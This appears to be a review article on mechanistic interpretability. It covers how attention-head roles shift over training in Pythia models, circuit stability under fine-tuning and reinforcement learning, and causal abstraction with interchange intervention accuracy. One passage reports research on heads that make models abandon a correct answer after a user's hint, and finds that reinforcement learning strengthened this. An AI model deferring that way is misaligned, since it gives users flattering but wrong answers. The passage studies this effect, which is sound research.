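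Real heads are less simple, because a head's contribution depends on several weights multiplied together. Its value weights determine what it reads, for example, and its output weights determine how it writes the result. Suppose each head's contribution is a product of two equal weights, and weight decay acts on each weight. A contribution of size $p$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(1-\text{total}-k).$$

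Both heads now grow or shrink by the same percentage, so their shares stay the same. Weight decay no longer rebalances them, because its penalty depends only on their total.

| Case | Head $a$ | Head $b$ | Total | Share of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10% |
| One weight per head, decay only ($k=0.1$), time 10 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 35% |
| One weight per head, competing job ($k=0.01$, $c=0.5$), settled | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 98% |
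| Two weights per head, decay only ($k=0.1$), settled | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |

A competing job can still push head $a$ out when each contribution is a product, but head $b$'s starting point matters more. If both of head $b$'s weights are zero, it contributes nothing and stays at zero. If they start very small, its contribution grows slowly at first, and with the same $k$ and $c$ as before, the total falls to about 0.66 before head $b$ can make up the difference. The total falls less if the incoming head is already contributing, as head 13.7 was in Pythia 1B while head 15.7 was still dominant.

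### Different training runs choose different heads

If the loss cares little about which head holds a role, separate training runs should settle on different heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 kinds of small transformer from scratch, each 5 or 50 times with different random seeds. To measure how reliably a head reappears, they compared its attention pattern on a set of prompts with those of all heads in the same layer of another run. They kept the best match and averaged it over the other runs:

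$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_j\ \bar s_n(h,j).$$

Here $h$ is a head in run $m$, $N$ is the number of runs, and $\bar s_n(h,j)$ is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of $h$ and head $j$ in run $n$. In one eight-layer model, the layer average ranged from 1.0 in the most stable layer to about 0.70 in the least stable. Heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match.

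Part of that dip may come from the measure, because a head is easier to match when it resembles many others, and the middle heads also differed most from their neighbors. Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream was much more stable than the heads, which fits the idea that different heads can produce a similar total. But they used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

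The matching step deals with differences in head numbering between runs. These will arise even if nothing else differs, because swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, gives exactly the same model. The agreement results involve more than renumbering within a layer, because the final leading heads in the ten Pythia-410M runs were in layers ranging from 16 to 23.

Variation between runs shows that several arrangements of heads work, but not that training can move from one to another without a large rise in loss. Two arrangements could work equally well and still be separated by a region of high loss. Turnover within a run is the evidence that training can move between at least some of them without crossing such a region.

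### What sets the heads moving

Weight decay could move heads toward a preferred arrangement, as it does in the one-weight version of the toy model. Bali and colleagues repeated their training after replacing Adam with AdamW, an optimizer with built-in weight decay. Heads then matched better across runs in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP layers, while the models predicted text about equally well with either optimizer. Matching improved little in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers.

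So weight decay seems to narrow the range of arrangements in which training ends, but the study looked only at finished models. If early training arranges the roles differently, a preferred arrangement would cause turnover later, but it would also tend to stop turnover once the model reached it. Equal sharing also doesn't match what happened in Pythia 1B, where agreement became more concentrated in one head. Counting the changes within matched runs, with and without weight decay, would show whether weight decay causes more turnover than it prevents.

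Competition from other roles has more direct support. In Pythia, Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads that became function-vector heads, and head 4.6 in Pythia-160M was an induction head at the end of training, long after it had stopped scoring as a name mover. These heads had other roles, but the evidence does not show that those roles caused them to drop their earlier ones. Some other change could have ended a head's earlier role before it took on the new one.

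The induction heads that became attention sinks fit this explanation less well, since sinks have little known function. Xu also found that as heads lost their induction pattern, their outputs varied in fewer directions, so they seemed to be going idle, at least on the random tokens Xu used. If competition is the cause, the new role should begin to grow before the old one starts to decline, and closely spaced checkpoints could show whether it does.

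Loss spikes may cause a different kind of change. In the toy model, a spike would throw the weights out of the valley, and they could return to a distant point on the valley floor. The two Pythia-410M runs with spikes replaced nearly all their subject neurons between the last two checkpoints examined. In the eight other runs, at least 93% of the smaller neuron group was also in the larger one.

The evidence that spikes change the leading head is much weaker. The leading head changed in both runs with spikes, but also in four of the eight runs without them. If spikes made no difference, there would still be a one in three chance that both runs with spikes were among the six that changed. Yao and colleagues list the leading heads of these runs only at steps 2,000 and 143,000, so the changes may not have coincided with the spikes. In Pythia 1B, the leading head changed gradually.

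Another explanation, which Yao and colleagues propose but did not test, is that a diffuse early circuit forms partly by chance from useful features and then serves as a scaffold for a sparser, more specialized one. The shrinking groups of neurons are consistent with this. But the groups also shrank in the four runs that kept their leading head, so a circuit can become sparser without replacing its main heads.

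In *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in a small experiment that a temporary aid can help a lasting circuit form. They trained two-layer models to look up the value paired with a key. They added a learned bias that steered attention by position, and varied when and how they removed it.

| Treatment of the bias | Accuracy without the bias |
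|---|---|
| Absent throughout training | 9% |
| Present throughout training | 10% |
| Faded out between steps 600 and 1,050 | 73% |
| Switched off at step 600 | 10% |
| Switched off at step 1,050 | 29% |
| Removed after normal training, followed by 2,550 more steps | 18% |

The model trained with the bias throughout scored 77% as long as the bias stayed on, so it had come to depend on the bias. In three runs in which the bias faded gradually, the main retrieval head was 1.0, 1.3 or 1.1, depending on the seed. Heads became important at the same point in each run, by step 1,200, shortly after the bias had disappeared. Yang and colleagues checked only every 300 steps, so the timing could have varied somewhat.

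This is only an analogy for what happened in Pythia. The researchers controlled the bias from outside the model, whereas Yao and colleagues' scaffold would consist of the model's own neurons and heads. Some tasks also need no such aid. In the same study, models learned linear regression about as well without the bias. To test the idea in Pythia 1B, one could resume training from step 2,000 with head 15.7 removed. If head 13.7 needs head 15.7 as a scaffold, it should develop later or not at all. If head 15.7 just performed the role first, head 13.7 should take over sooner, because more of the error would be left for it to correct.

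### An ablation before the switch

Existing checkpoints could help show whether self-repair prepares a head to take over a role. Researchers could remove the outgoing head at a checkpoint before a known switch and check whether its eventual replacement already compensates for the loss.

The replacement has to be in a later layer. Among the agreement models, the best candidate is seed 6 of Pythia-410M, where head 21.6 led at step 2,000 and head 22.4 led at the end. In seed 4, the lead also moved to a later layer, but that run had a loss spike. The researcher would first use the checkpoints in between to find when head 22.4 began to gain importance, then work with several earlier checkpoints.

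At each of these, the researcher would measure head 22.4's direct effect on the choice of verb twice, first in the intact model and then after replacing head 21.6's output with an average. The increase shows how strongly head 22.4 responds to the removal of head 21.6. Gong and colleagues used the same comparison to find backup heads. The researcher would then remove head 21.6 again while holding head 22.4 at its normal output. If the agreement score falls further than it did when head 22.4 was free to respond, that response was supporting the answer.

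The test needs two comparisons. The first is between head 22.4 and other heads in layer 22 that have a similar effect in the intact model but never become the leader. The second is between removing head 21.6 and removing other heads whose loss does about as much damage, to check that head 22.4 isn't reacting to just any disturbance. The researcher could also run the test on Pythia 1B's switch from head 15.7 to head 13.7. The replacement comes earlier in the model there, so its response must be exactly zero, and any other result would reveal an error in the code.

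If self-repair prepares the switch, head 22.4 should respond more than the matched heads when head 21.6 is removed, even before head 22.4 starts contributing more in the intact model. If the two heads shared the role, head 22.4 would already contribute in the intact model, and removing head 21.6 would change that contribution very little. If neither pattern appears, head 22.4 probably took on the role later in training for some other reason.

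The test needs several switches, perhaps including those among induction heads, because with ten matched heads for comparison, the future leader would show the largest response by chance one time in eleven. Even a clear pattern would not show that covering for a head leads to replacing it, since a head that reads the right information might be good at both. It would help to resume training from before the switch in two copies of the model, one left alone and one in which head 22.4 cannot react to changes in head 21.6. If self-repair drives the exchange, the switch should happen later in the second copy or not at all.

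## Further training that keeps the algorithm and training that replaces it

Heads can swap roles with little effect on the output, but further training still replaces the algorithm in some models. Evidence that an algorithm persisted is therefore strongest when the same test would have detected a replacement.

### A switch of training text

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu followed a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters that trained for 17,600 steps on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and then on OpenWebText, a similar collection. Just before the switch, five heads (7.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.8 and 8.10) passed the induction screen. After 8,000 more steps, the same five passed and no others did, so the overlap was 1.00.

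Xu also checked that the five heads had not gone idle, by measuring how varied their outputs were. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a matrix containing one head's outputs on 2,000 sequences, the participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

A head that writes in the same direction on every sequence has a ratio of 1, and one that spreads its output evenly over ten directions has a ratio of 10. The ratios of all five heads stayed high after the switch.

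This test was unlikely to fail, though, because the second phase covered only about 0.5 billion tokens of English web text, a quarter of the number between neighboring Pythia checkpoints. The larger models whose first and final induction circuits overlapped by about 0.3 changed over hundreds of billions of tokens. Xu also doesn't report ablating the five heads after the switch.

The same study has better causal evidence from one training run of a 51-million-parameter model. Removing the same four heads lowered the model's accuracy at retrieving a code word from 98% to 40% at step 800, from 84% to 15% at step 4,000, and from 99.5% to 17% at step 10,000. At the first two checkpoints, removing four other heads from the same layer made almost no difference.

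### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Each prompt in their task lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the".

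Path patching in Llama-7B revealed a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. Structure readers act at the first mention of the box's label and gather information about that part of the list. Position detectors act at the label in the question and use that information to find the right object's position. Position transmitters carry the position to the final token, where value fetchers use it to attend to the object and copy it.

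Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads active in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of each remaining head with an average. Guessing randomly among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
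| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, few trainable weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% at most. In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit was more accurate than the full Llama-7B but did not account for all of those models' accuracy. A new search in them found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original 72. The Jaccard overlap is therefore about 72/175, or 0.41, even though almost none of the original heads were dropped.

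To test the algorithm, Prakash and colleagues had to find out what information each group of heads passes on. Suppose one prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X. A second prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, then asks about Box C. They run the first prompt but patch some heads, replacing their outputs with those from the second. The model should then predict "computer" if those heads carry the object itself, or "cross", the third object in the first prompt, if they carry its position. Another pair of prompts tests whether heads carry the box's label. A method called desiderata-based component masking learns which heads to patch to produce each outcome.

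In Llama-7B, about 70% of the position detectors and position transmitters carried position, and all the value fetchers carried the object. The structure readers matched none of the three hypotheses. Patching the same heads in the fine-tuned models gave the same pattern. If a fine-tuned model had begun to track labels, it would have produced a different word in this test.

Prakash and colleagues also patched between models, giving Llama-7B the outputs that Goat-7B's or FLoat-7B's heads produced on the same prompt. With the value fetchers' outputs, Llama-7B matched the fine-tuned models' accuracy. This is little evidence about the algorithm, because value fetchers write the answer, and a better answer raises accuracy however it was computed. The position transmitters' outputs are stronger evidence. They also raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially, even though Llama-7B's own value fetchers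 had to use the position signal, so the fine-tuned models must still encode position in a form that the original model can use.

However, Llama-7B could already do this task two thirds of the time, and none of the fine-tuning was for this task. Training a model on something it does badly might be more likely to change the algorithm.

### Heads that post-training makes more influential

Post-training for a chat model usually combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied how these stages affect the heads that make a model abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, replacing eight heads' outputs with those from a run without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Doing the same to random sets of eight heads reversed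 at most 8%.

Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of these heads from the original model into the post-trained one, which then followed hints about as often as before. If post-training had built this behavior into the heads, restoring their old weights should have removed it. Copying early layers from the post-trained model into the original did change how often the original followed hints, so the procedure could detect an effect.

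Reinforcement learning made the hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues took the checkpoints before and after this stage in two 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. They ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. If $s$ is the amount by which a hint raises the probability of the wrong answer, the share of the difference that the swap transfers is

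$$M = \frac{s_{\text{swapped}} - s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{other}} - s_{\text{own}}}.$$

$M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both directions and both models. It stayed below 0.3 for swaps in random sets of six layers, once the researchers excluded layers that contained the hint-following heads.

The same heads seem to stay in use while changes in earlier layers make them more influential. The evidence that the algorithm is unchanged is weaker here than for entity tracking, because Gupta and colleagues traced the path between the two main types of head in only one model, and random heads also affected the answer through that path.

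### Counting the heads and edges that change

Most circuit studies of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning report which parts enter and leave the circuit, without testing what those parts do.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that the models did badly at first. Pythia-1.4B, for example, solved 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 before fine-tuning and about 80% afterward. At each checkpoint, they kept the 5% of edges that EAP-IG scored highest. They counted the nodes and edges that changed between consecutive checkpoints and divided each count by the number in the first circuit. Averaged over fine-tuning, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing parts, whereas Prakash and colleagues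 found that it added heads.

A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so edges would change faster than nodes even if the changes were random. But the edge changes are probably not all noise. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on the same arithmetic task reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five random layers. That suggests where in the model fine-tuning acts, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning replaced an algorithm. A model that is wrong 82% of the time may have no working algorithm to replace, and its circuit can still be faithful by reproducing its errors.

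Edges can also change quickly when the new training text resembles the old. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracks fact-recall circuits during continued pre-training on text that matches the original data. Various edges disappeared during the first pass through the new text, and overlap with the original circuit kept falling. Xu's five induction heads stayed the same under a similar change. However, Xu screened heads, which are more stable than edges, and the model was not learning new facts about induction.

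Comparing heads raises a different problem when the circuits are large. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first by supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct answers, and then by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Heads in circuit, of 576 | Share of original circuit's heads retained | Share expected by chance |
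|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 296 | 68% | 51% |

The chance figures assume circuits of the same size drawn at random. The supervised model's circuit resembles the original only slightly more than a random one would. (A chart in the same paper gives 59.0% and 72.5% retained.) Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better. But reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the higher share of retained heads means either that lost heads returned or that the method for finding circuits does not reliably find the same heads. The researchers also identified the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, rather than tests of the abilities that fine-tuning might have damaged.

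*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) studied models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. After distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, the circuit kept about two thirds of its original attention heads and all its MLP layers. Supervised fine-tuning added heads, most of which stayed. Under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

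Park and colleagues' comparison of the original model with the reasoning model is flawed because each model's normal prompts contained its own style of answer, while its corrupted prompts contained the other model's style. Some heads may therefore differ because the text did. The ablations are also inconclusive. Removing the new heads from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a 30-problem mathematics contest from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Removing them from the 7-billion-parameter version raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

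Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared edge scores in four pairs of models on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning generally made the scores larger on average and less concentrated in a few edges. The changes were weak or inconsistent after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Such averages do not show whether individual heads changed their roles.

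Comparing only the first and last models can also miss changes in between. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that fine-tuning on corrupted data damaged a model's Greater-Than circuit and that retraining on clean data for three epochs restored it. Head 9.1 and the MLP in layer 9 returned to their earlier behavior.

### Two cases in which the algorithm changes

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 113. The model first memorizes the training examples. Meanwhile it gradually develops a general method that treats each number as an angle and addition as a rotation. With $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, the model can combine the two inputs using identities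 such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then favors the answer $c$ that maximizes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is the correct remainder. Later in training, the memorizing components disappear. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarizes this work and explains that performance on new examples jumps only during that cleanup, after the general method has formed. Both methods answer the training examples correctly, so accuracy on those examples would not reveal the replacement. A list of heads might not reveal it either, because both methods use the model's only layer.

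In the second case, the model reuses heads from the old algorithm. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer to label handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters with their labels and then a third character to label. One of the first two always belongs to the same class as the third, so the model can copy the label from the matching example. Because each class keeps the same label throughout training, the model can also memorize the labels and use the sequence only to narrow the choice to the two labels it contains.

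Copying the label from the example and recalling the label memorized in training give the same answer on normal sequences, so Singh and colleagues swapped the labels to tell the two strategies apart. If class X had label 24 in training and class Y had label 25, a swapped sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then ends with X for the model to label. Copying gives 25 and recall gives 24. The model mostly copied early in training, but by the end it always used the memorized label.

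The change happened in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. To check this, Singh and colleagues put the second layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints. The swap hardly affected behavior in checkpoints saved after the second layer had first formed. When they instead froze the first layer at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the balance between the strategies stopped changing.

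The second-layer heads began as induction heads and ended by attending to the memorized label. They still attended to a label and copied it, and their own weights had barely changed in any important way. The difference came from the first layer, which gave them different information about which label to choose. Screening the heads by their attention patterns would miss this continuity and suggest that they had lost their role.

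Whether the replacement happened depended on the data. The matching example was normally a different drawing from the same class. When Singh and colleagues made it identical to the character in question, copying from the example became easier, and the model kept copying. The same change preserved copying in a 12-layer model with MLP layers.

### Heads and algorithms in four combinations

Here, a head list means a list of the heads that matter for the task, without their roles.

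| | Algorithm kept | Algorithm replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Components kept | Entity tracking in Vicuna-7B; probably hint-following after reinforcement learning. Head list: no change. Algorithm test: no change. | Character labeling. Head list: probably no change, since both layers matter throughout. Algorithm test: change. |
| Components changed | Name completion in Pythia-160M, where heads exchanged roles; entity tracking in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which added heads. Head list: change. Algorithm test: no change. | Modular addition, if parts of the weights count as components. Head list: possibly no change, because it is too coarse. Algorithm test: change. |

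Xu's 124-million-parameter model belongs in the top row, but its column is uncertain without a test of the algorithm. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads in Pythia turn into function-vector heads. This may be a case of full-size language models keeping their components while replacing the algorithm, but only if the model stopped using induction for few-shot learning.

Comparing only the lists of heads would make character labeling look as stable as entity tracking in Vicuna-7B. Anyone who plans to monitor or edit particular heads still needs those lists, because an algorithm test would miss the exchange of name movers in Pythia-160M. The algorithm test also has to use inputs for which the possible algorithms give different answers, such as the swapped labels, because ordinary accuracy can stay high in all four cells.

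### What to recheck at a later checkpoint

Before using an old circuit on a later checkpoint, a researcher should score the heads' roles again. The scoring has to cover every head in the model, because checking only the old heads would miss new ones. It should also include heads that supply information to the rest of the circuit, since changes in those heads replaced the algorithm in the character-labeling model.

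The next check is the effect of removing the old heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare it with the effect of removing equally many random components of the same types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random components} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If a model scores 80% intact, 72% without the random components and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is (72 − 20)/80, or 65%. But a random control may not be enough. Across five models and six tasks, Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Researchers should therefore also remove an unrelated task's circuit, and measure probabilities as well as top answers so that ghost heads don't distort the result.

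Any new search should use the original discovery method, because different methods can find different circuits for the same task and model. Li and Subramani found that circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching overlapped by 0.23 on average in that case, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

The last check measures how much of each step the known heads explain, using path-patching ratios like those for name completion in Pythia. It helps to calculate each ratio twice, once with the old list of heads and once after reclassifying all heads. Suppose the old name movers and copy-suppression heads explained 83% of the output step at the first checkpoint but only 31% now. If the reclassified heads explain 83%, other heads have taken over the known roles, and the researcher can update the list. If they also explain only 31%, something outside the known roles now does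 most of that step, and the researcher has to work out the algorithm again.

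## Whether "the circuit" means the heads or the algorithm

Suppose a name-mover head loses its role during training, another head takes over, and the model completes sentences as well as before. One researcher could report that the circuit changed and another that it stayed the same. Both could be right, because researchers use "circuit" to mean a particular set of components, an arrangement of roles, or an algorithm.

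### Three uses of the word

In its narrowest use, "circuit" means a particular subgraph. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network's neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. Bayat Makou and colleagues also require the subgraph to recover much of the model's performance, and they accept that the circuit found depends on how a researcher selects edges and measures faithfulness. On this definition, two checkpoints have the same circuit if their subgraphs have the same nodes and edges, so replacing a name mover head produces a different circuit.

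A list of nodes is meaningful within one training run, because head 9.4 at a late checkpoint is the earlier head 9.4 with adjusted weights. It is much less meaningful across runs, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even within a run, the same nodes can start computing something else as their weights change.

Other researchers use "circuit" to mean roles and the connections between them. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes an induction circuit as an induction head and a previous-token head. Any heads with the right behavior and connection can fill those roles. Two checkpoints then have the same circuit if heads of the same types interact in the same way. Replacing a name mover leaves the circuit unchanged as long as the new head also copies names and uses the output of S-inhibition heads to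 direct its attention. A head that copies names may not meet the second condition. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M scored as a name mover for a while, but it was too early in the model to read from the S-inhibition heads of the final circuit.

In its broadest use, "the circuit" means the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use "the same circuit" for name completion, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Models of different sizes can't have the same subgraph, and Sun and Toneva ask whether two models implement the same high-level algorithm. In the formal part of the paper, however, they use "circuit" for the detailed computation and "interpretation" for the algorithm. In the broad sense, the circuit stays the same when a name mover is replaced, provided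 that the steps and the information passed between them stay the same.

Two circuits can implement the same algorithm with different types of head if more than one type can do a given step. For example, Pythia-160M detects the repeated name with induction heads alone, while larger Pythia models also use duplicate-token heads.

| Change between two checkpoints | Same subgraph? | Same roles? | Same algorithm? |
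|---|---|---|---|
| A different head becomes the name mover | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate-token heads replace induction heads in detecting the repeated name | No | No | Yes, if the algorithm requires only that something detects the repetition |
| The S-inhibition heads stop signaling where the repeated name stood and signal which name it was | Yes | Yes | No, if the algorithm specifies the signal |

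The last column depends on how much detail the algorithm includes, so "the same algorithm" needs a more exact definition.

### Swapping values in the algorithm and in the network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The algorithm has a few variables with readable values, and the network has a great many numerical ones. The paper compares this with what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level of analysis, which lies between a system's physical details and its observable behavior.

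Their worked example is a network that takes two pairs of shapes as input. It should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. A simple algorithm computes whether the first pair matches ($Y_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($Y_2$), then checks whether $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are equal.

An alignment maps the algorithm to the network by giving each variable its own group of neurons and specifying which activations of that group represent each value. In the example, $Y_1$ gets four neurons in the first hidden layer, $Y_2$ gets the other four, and the neurons in later hidden layers correspond to no variable.

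To test the alignment, a researcher runs the network on a base input and replaces one group's activations with those from a source input. This is an interchange intervention, and most activation patching is a case of it. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". Suppose the source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". If we copy $Y_1$ from the source into the base, neither pair counts as matching and the algorithm outputs "true". The network should do the same when we copy the four neurons for $Y_1$. It can't pass by repeating an earlier answer, because both were "false".

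Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\;\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's answer under } i = \text{algorithm's answer under } \omega(i)\big].$$

Here $i$ is a swap in the network, $\omega(i)$ is the matching swap in the algorithm, and the bracket equals 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. With 81 possible inputs, there are 81³, or 531,441, ways to choose a base and separate sources for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Geiger and colleagues set the example network's weights by hand so that it passes every test. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an algorithm with an IIA of 100% abstracts the network exactly, while a lower score means the abstraction is approximate. The same algorithm fits a network trained on the task after the hidden layer's coordinates are rotated,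 so the algorithm's variables correspond to directions instead of single neurons.

### A fixed algorithm with a changing map

The same test works for name completion. The variable $P$ is whether the repeated name was introduced first or second, and $A$ is the answer. The base prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", so $P$ is "first". The source prompt is "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", so $P$ is "second". Copying $P$ from the source into the base makes the algorithm treat Mary as the repeated name and answer "John", which is not the answer to either prompt.

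In the network, the researcher would copy the S-inhibition heads' outputs at the final "to". This swap reverses the position signal and replaces the token signal with one for an unrelated name, so the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 small predicts a logit difference of about −2.31, meaning the model should prefer "John". If the S-inhibition heads signaled only the identity of the name, the logit difference would be near zero, since "Anna" doesn't occur in the base prompt. The swap would therefore reveal the change in the last row of the table above, which a list of heads and roles would not show.

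Now suppose that $A$ corresponds to the combined output of heads h1 and h2 at an early checkpoint, and that h3 has replaced h1 by a later checkpoint. In the later map, $A$ corresponds to the combined output of h2 and h3, and h1 no longer corresponds to any variable. If IIA is high at each checkpoint under that checkpoint's own map, the algorithm has stayed the same while its location has changed.

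The values in the map can change too. The same S-inhibition heads might come to represent "first" and "second" with different activation patterns, as long as the name movers adapted to the new patterns. Patching a head's output from one checkpoint into the other would test for this. Prakash and colleagues similarly patched position signals from fine-tuned models into the original Llama-7B, which could still use them.

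The ratios that Tigges and colleagues computed during Pythia's training are based on the contributions of heads with known roles, so they are more direct evidence of a stable arrangement of roles than of a stable algorithm.

### Descriptions that fit everything

One objection is that any two mechanisms become the same if the description is coarse enough. Geiger and colleagues themselves point out that a causal model with just two variables, an input and an output, can represent any behavior. Two networks that always give the same answers would share this "algorithm" even if one had memorized the answers and the other calculated them.

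Sun and Toneva prove a general version of this point. If a researcher may choose any level of detail, having the same algorithm means only having the same behavior. Part of their proof uses a larger model that runs two unrelated mechanisms side by side and averages their outputs. Both mechanisms are valid simplifications of that model, so sharing an implementation doesn't make them alike.

The natural reply is to require the description to include variables between the input and the output, and to intervene on them. A two-variable description has nothing in between to swap, so we can only test whether its answers match. Even a little internal evidence can distinguish mechanisms that behave identically. He and colleagues built a network with feedback and a one-way chain that have exactly the same input–output behavior after a fixed delay. Input–output trials at that delay can never tell the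 two apart, but recordings from a single internal unit give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Intermediate variables are not enough if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that untrained models with random weights often reached an IIA above 0.8 on a logic task when the map was non-linear. Presumably their activations preserved most of the input, and the map was flexible enough to do the rest of the computation. Researchers therefore have to limit the allowed maps before they search, for example to whole heads or linear directions.

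Two further checks guard against a map that fits by accident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on control networks, such as copies with random weights or partly trained checkpoints. Pythia's release includes a checkpoint from before training, so if a search finds the name-completion algorithm there, the result is an artifact of the method. The other check is to test the map on new kinds of input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) warns that a variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, the variable should also work when the prices are in another currency.

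These requirements keep the comparison from being trivial, but researchers still have to choose how much detail to include when describing the algorithm. Pythia 1B plausibly kept its algorithm for subject-verb agreement, unless the relay through the preposition counts as one of the algorithm's variables. So a claim that an algorithm persisted is incomplete without a list of its variables.

### Several algorithms that fit one network

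A harder problem is that two different algorithms can pass the same strict test. Méloux and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their first example, they trained a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "at least one is true, but not both" or as "the first is true and the second is false, or the reverse", and these two algorithms have different intermediate values.

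In the first of two searches, they listed the network's subgraphs, ran each one as a separate network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each subgraph as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per subgraph, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate values. They found mappings with an IIA of 100% for both algorithms, 159 in total, not counting any that a larger mapping contained.

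Many of these explanations are incompatible, because they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with subgraphs, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted subgraph.

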